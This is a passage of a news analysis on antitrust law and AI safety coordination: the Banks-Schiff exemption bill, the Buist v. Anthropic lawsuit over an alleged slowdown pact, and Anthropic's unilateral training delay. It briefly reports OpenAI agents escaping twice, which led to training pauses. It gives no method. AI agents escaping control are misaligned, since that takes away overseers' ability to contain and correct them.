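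These lawyers disagree less than they seem to, because many kinds of cooperation carry little legal risk. An existing law gives joint research ventures the gentler rule of reason and limits any damages to the actual loss. It could protect two labs that studied a dangerous ability together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, such as a promise to stop building models with that ability. Felstead would like Congress to extend the law to short, reviewable pauses in response to a particular danger.

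The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help sooner. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

### The exemption and the lawsuit

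The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would solve only the easier part of the problem. According to Claims Journal, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. For example, OpenAI could warn Google that OpenAI's agents had tried to escape. As described there, the bill would not protect the two companies if they agreed to postpone their next models.

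Reports of the bill's progress conflict. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in mid-September that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations, which suggests that its place in the defence bill was less certain by then.

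Amodei had asked for something similar in his essay. He wanted the government to mediate between the labs, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for them or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He said they needed no waiver, and cited airlines as an industry where competitors help each other with safety. The talks had therefore begun before Amodei published his essay, so it is less surprising that Altman and Hassabis endorsed it so quickly. Bloomberg's report of the briefing, which Claims Journal carried, doesn't mention any agreement on pace.

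Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

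The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as acceptance, and call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

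The weak point in a legal case against the companies is whether there was an agreement at all. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work, and Musk endorsed an essay in three words. It is hard to say what either man had committed his company to do, or how a judge would tell whether he had done it. This vagueness may turn out to be the companies' best defence, though it also made the endorsements almost useless as promises.

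The plaintiffs' complaint is about who decides on a slowdown, a concern similar to that of critics such as Karpf. They don't claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled safety through private, self-serving agreements (ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

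The lawsuit could affect how the labs behave even if it fails. If OpenAI now delayed a model soon after Anthropic did, the plaintiffs could cite the delay as further evidence of an agreement. A cautious lawyer would advise each lab to decide independently, say that it had done so, and avoid linking its decision to any other lab's. But labs that wanted to reassure each other would need to link their decisions and say so.

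### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay that turned his plan into five principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI can design and build its successor without human help. More generally, it would control the pace of frontier AI development.

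Companies that obeyed a law of this kind would not be conspiring with one another, and penalties would make cheating less attractive even to a lab that expected its rivals to cheat. The law would still need evaluators who could measure progress and a Congress willing to pass it. Bloomberg reported in September that no AI bill was likely to pass before the end of the year, and President Trump has called fears of AI's existential risks "a hoax".

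Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. It had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, until January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue.

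He called these actions "voluntary and unilateral", which may simply be accurate but is also the safest description for a defendant in *Buist*.

Anthropic did more than it had said it would. In February it stopped promising to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and it could verify that they had. By November it was delaying a major training run without any proof that its competitors would do the same. Anthropic lost some of its lead by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of its intentions than any of the September endorsements.

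Anthropic's delay probably won't gain the world much time. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. By that estimate, Anthropic must wait two or three weeks to gain the world one day. One likely reason is that its researchers can keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, then apply what they learn when January comes. Another is that a different lab could reach those capabilities first. The exact number of days means little because the estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain future. But even a gain several times larger would be far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

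No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by 5 December, although five days is not long to decide on one. OpenAI had already paused its training after the July escape, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing again because its agents had escaped a second time. Both pauses came before Anthropic's and followed OpenAI's own failures, so they show that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong but are not evidence that it would match a competitor's pause. Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, published the same day as Amodei's essay, called for a shared limit on how capable AI may become but did not include a delay.

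Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019 that labs build trust through small steps, each of which would do a lab little harm if its rivals didn't reciprocate. Anthropic's delay fits that advice fairly well. If OpenAI or Google postponed a large training run and let evaluators confirm it, Anthropic would have some reason to wait longer next time. If neither does so before January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to start training on schedule or extend its delay alone.
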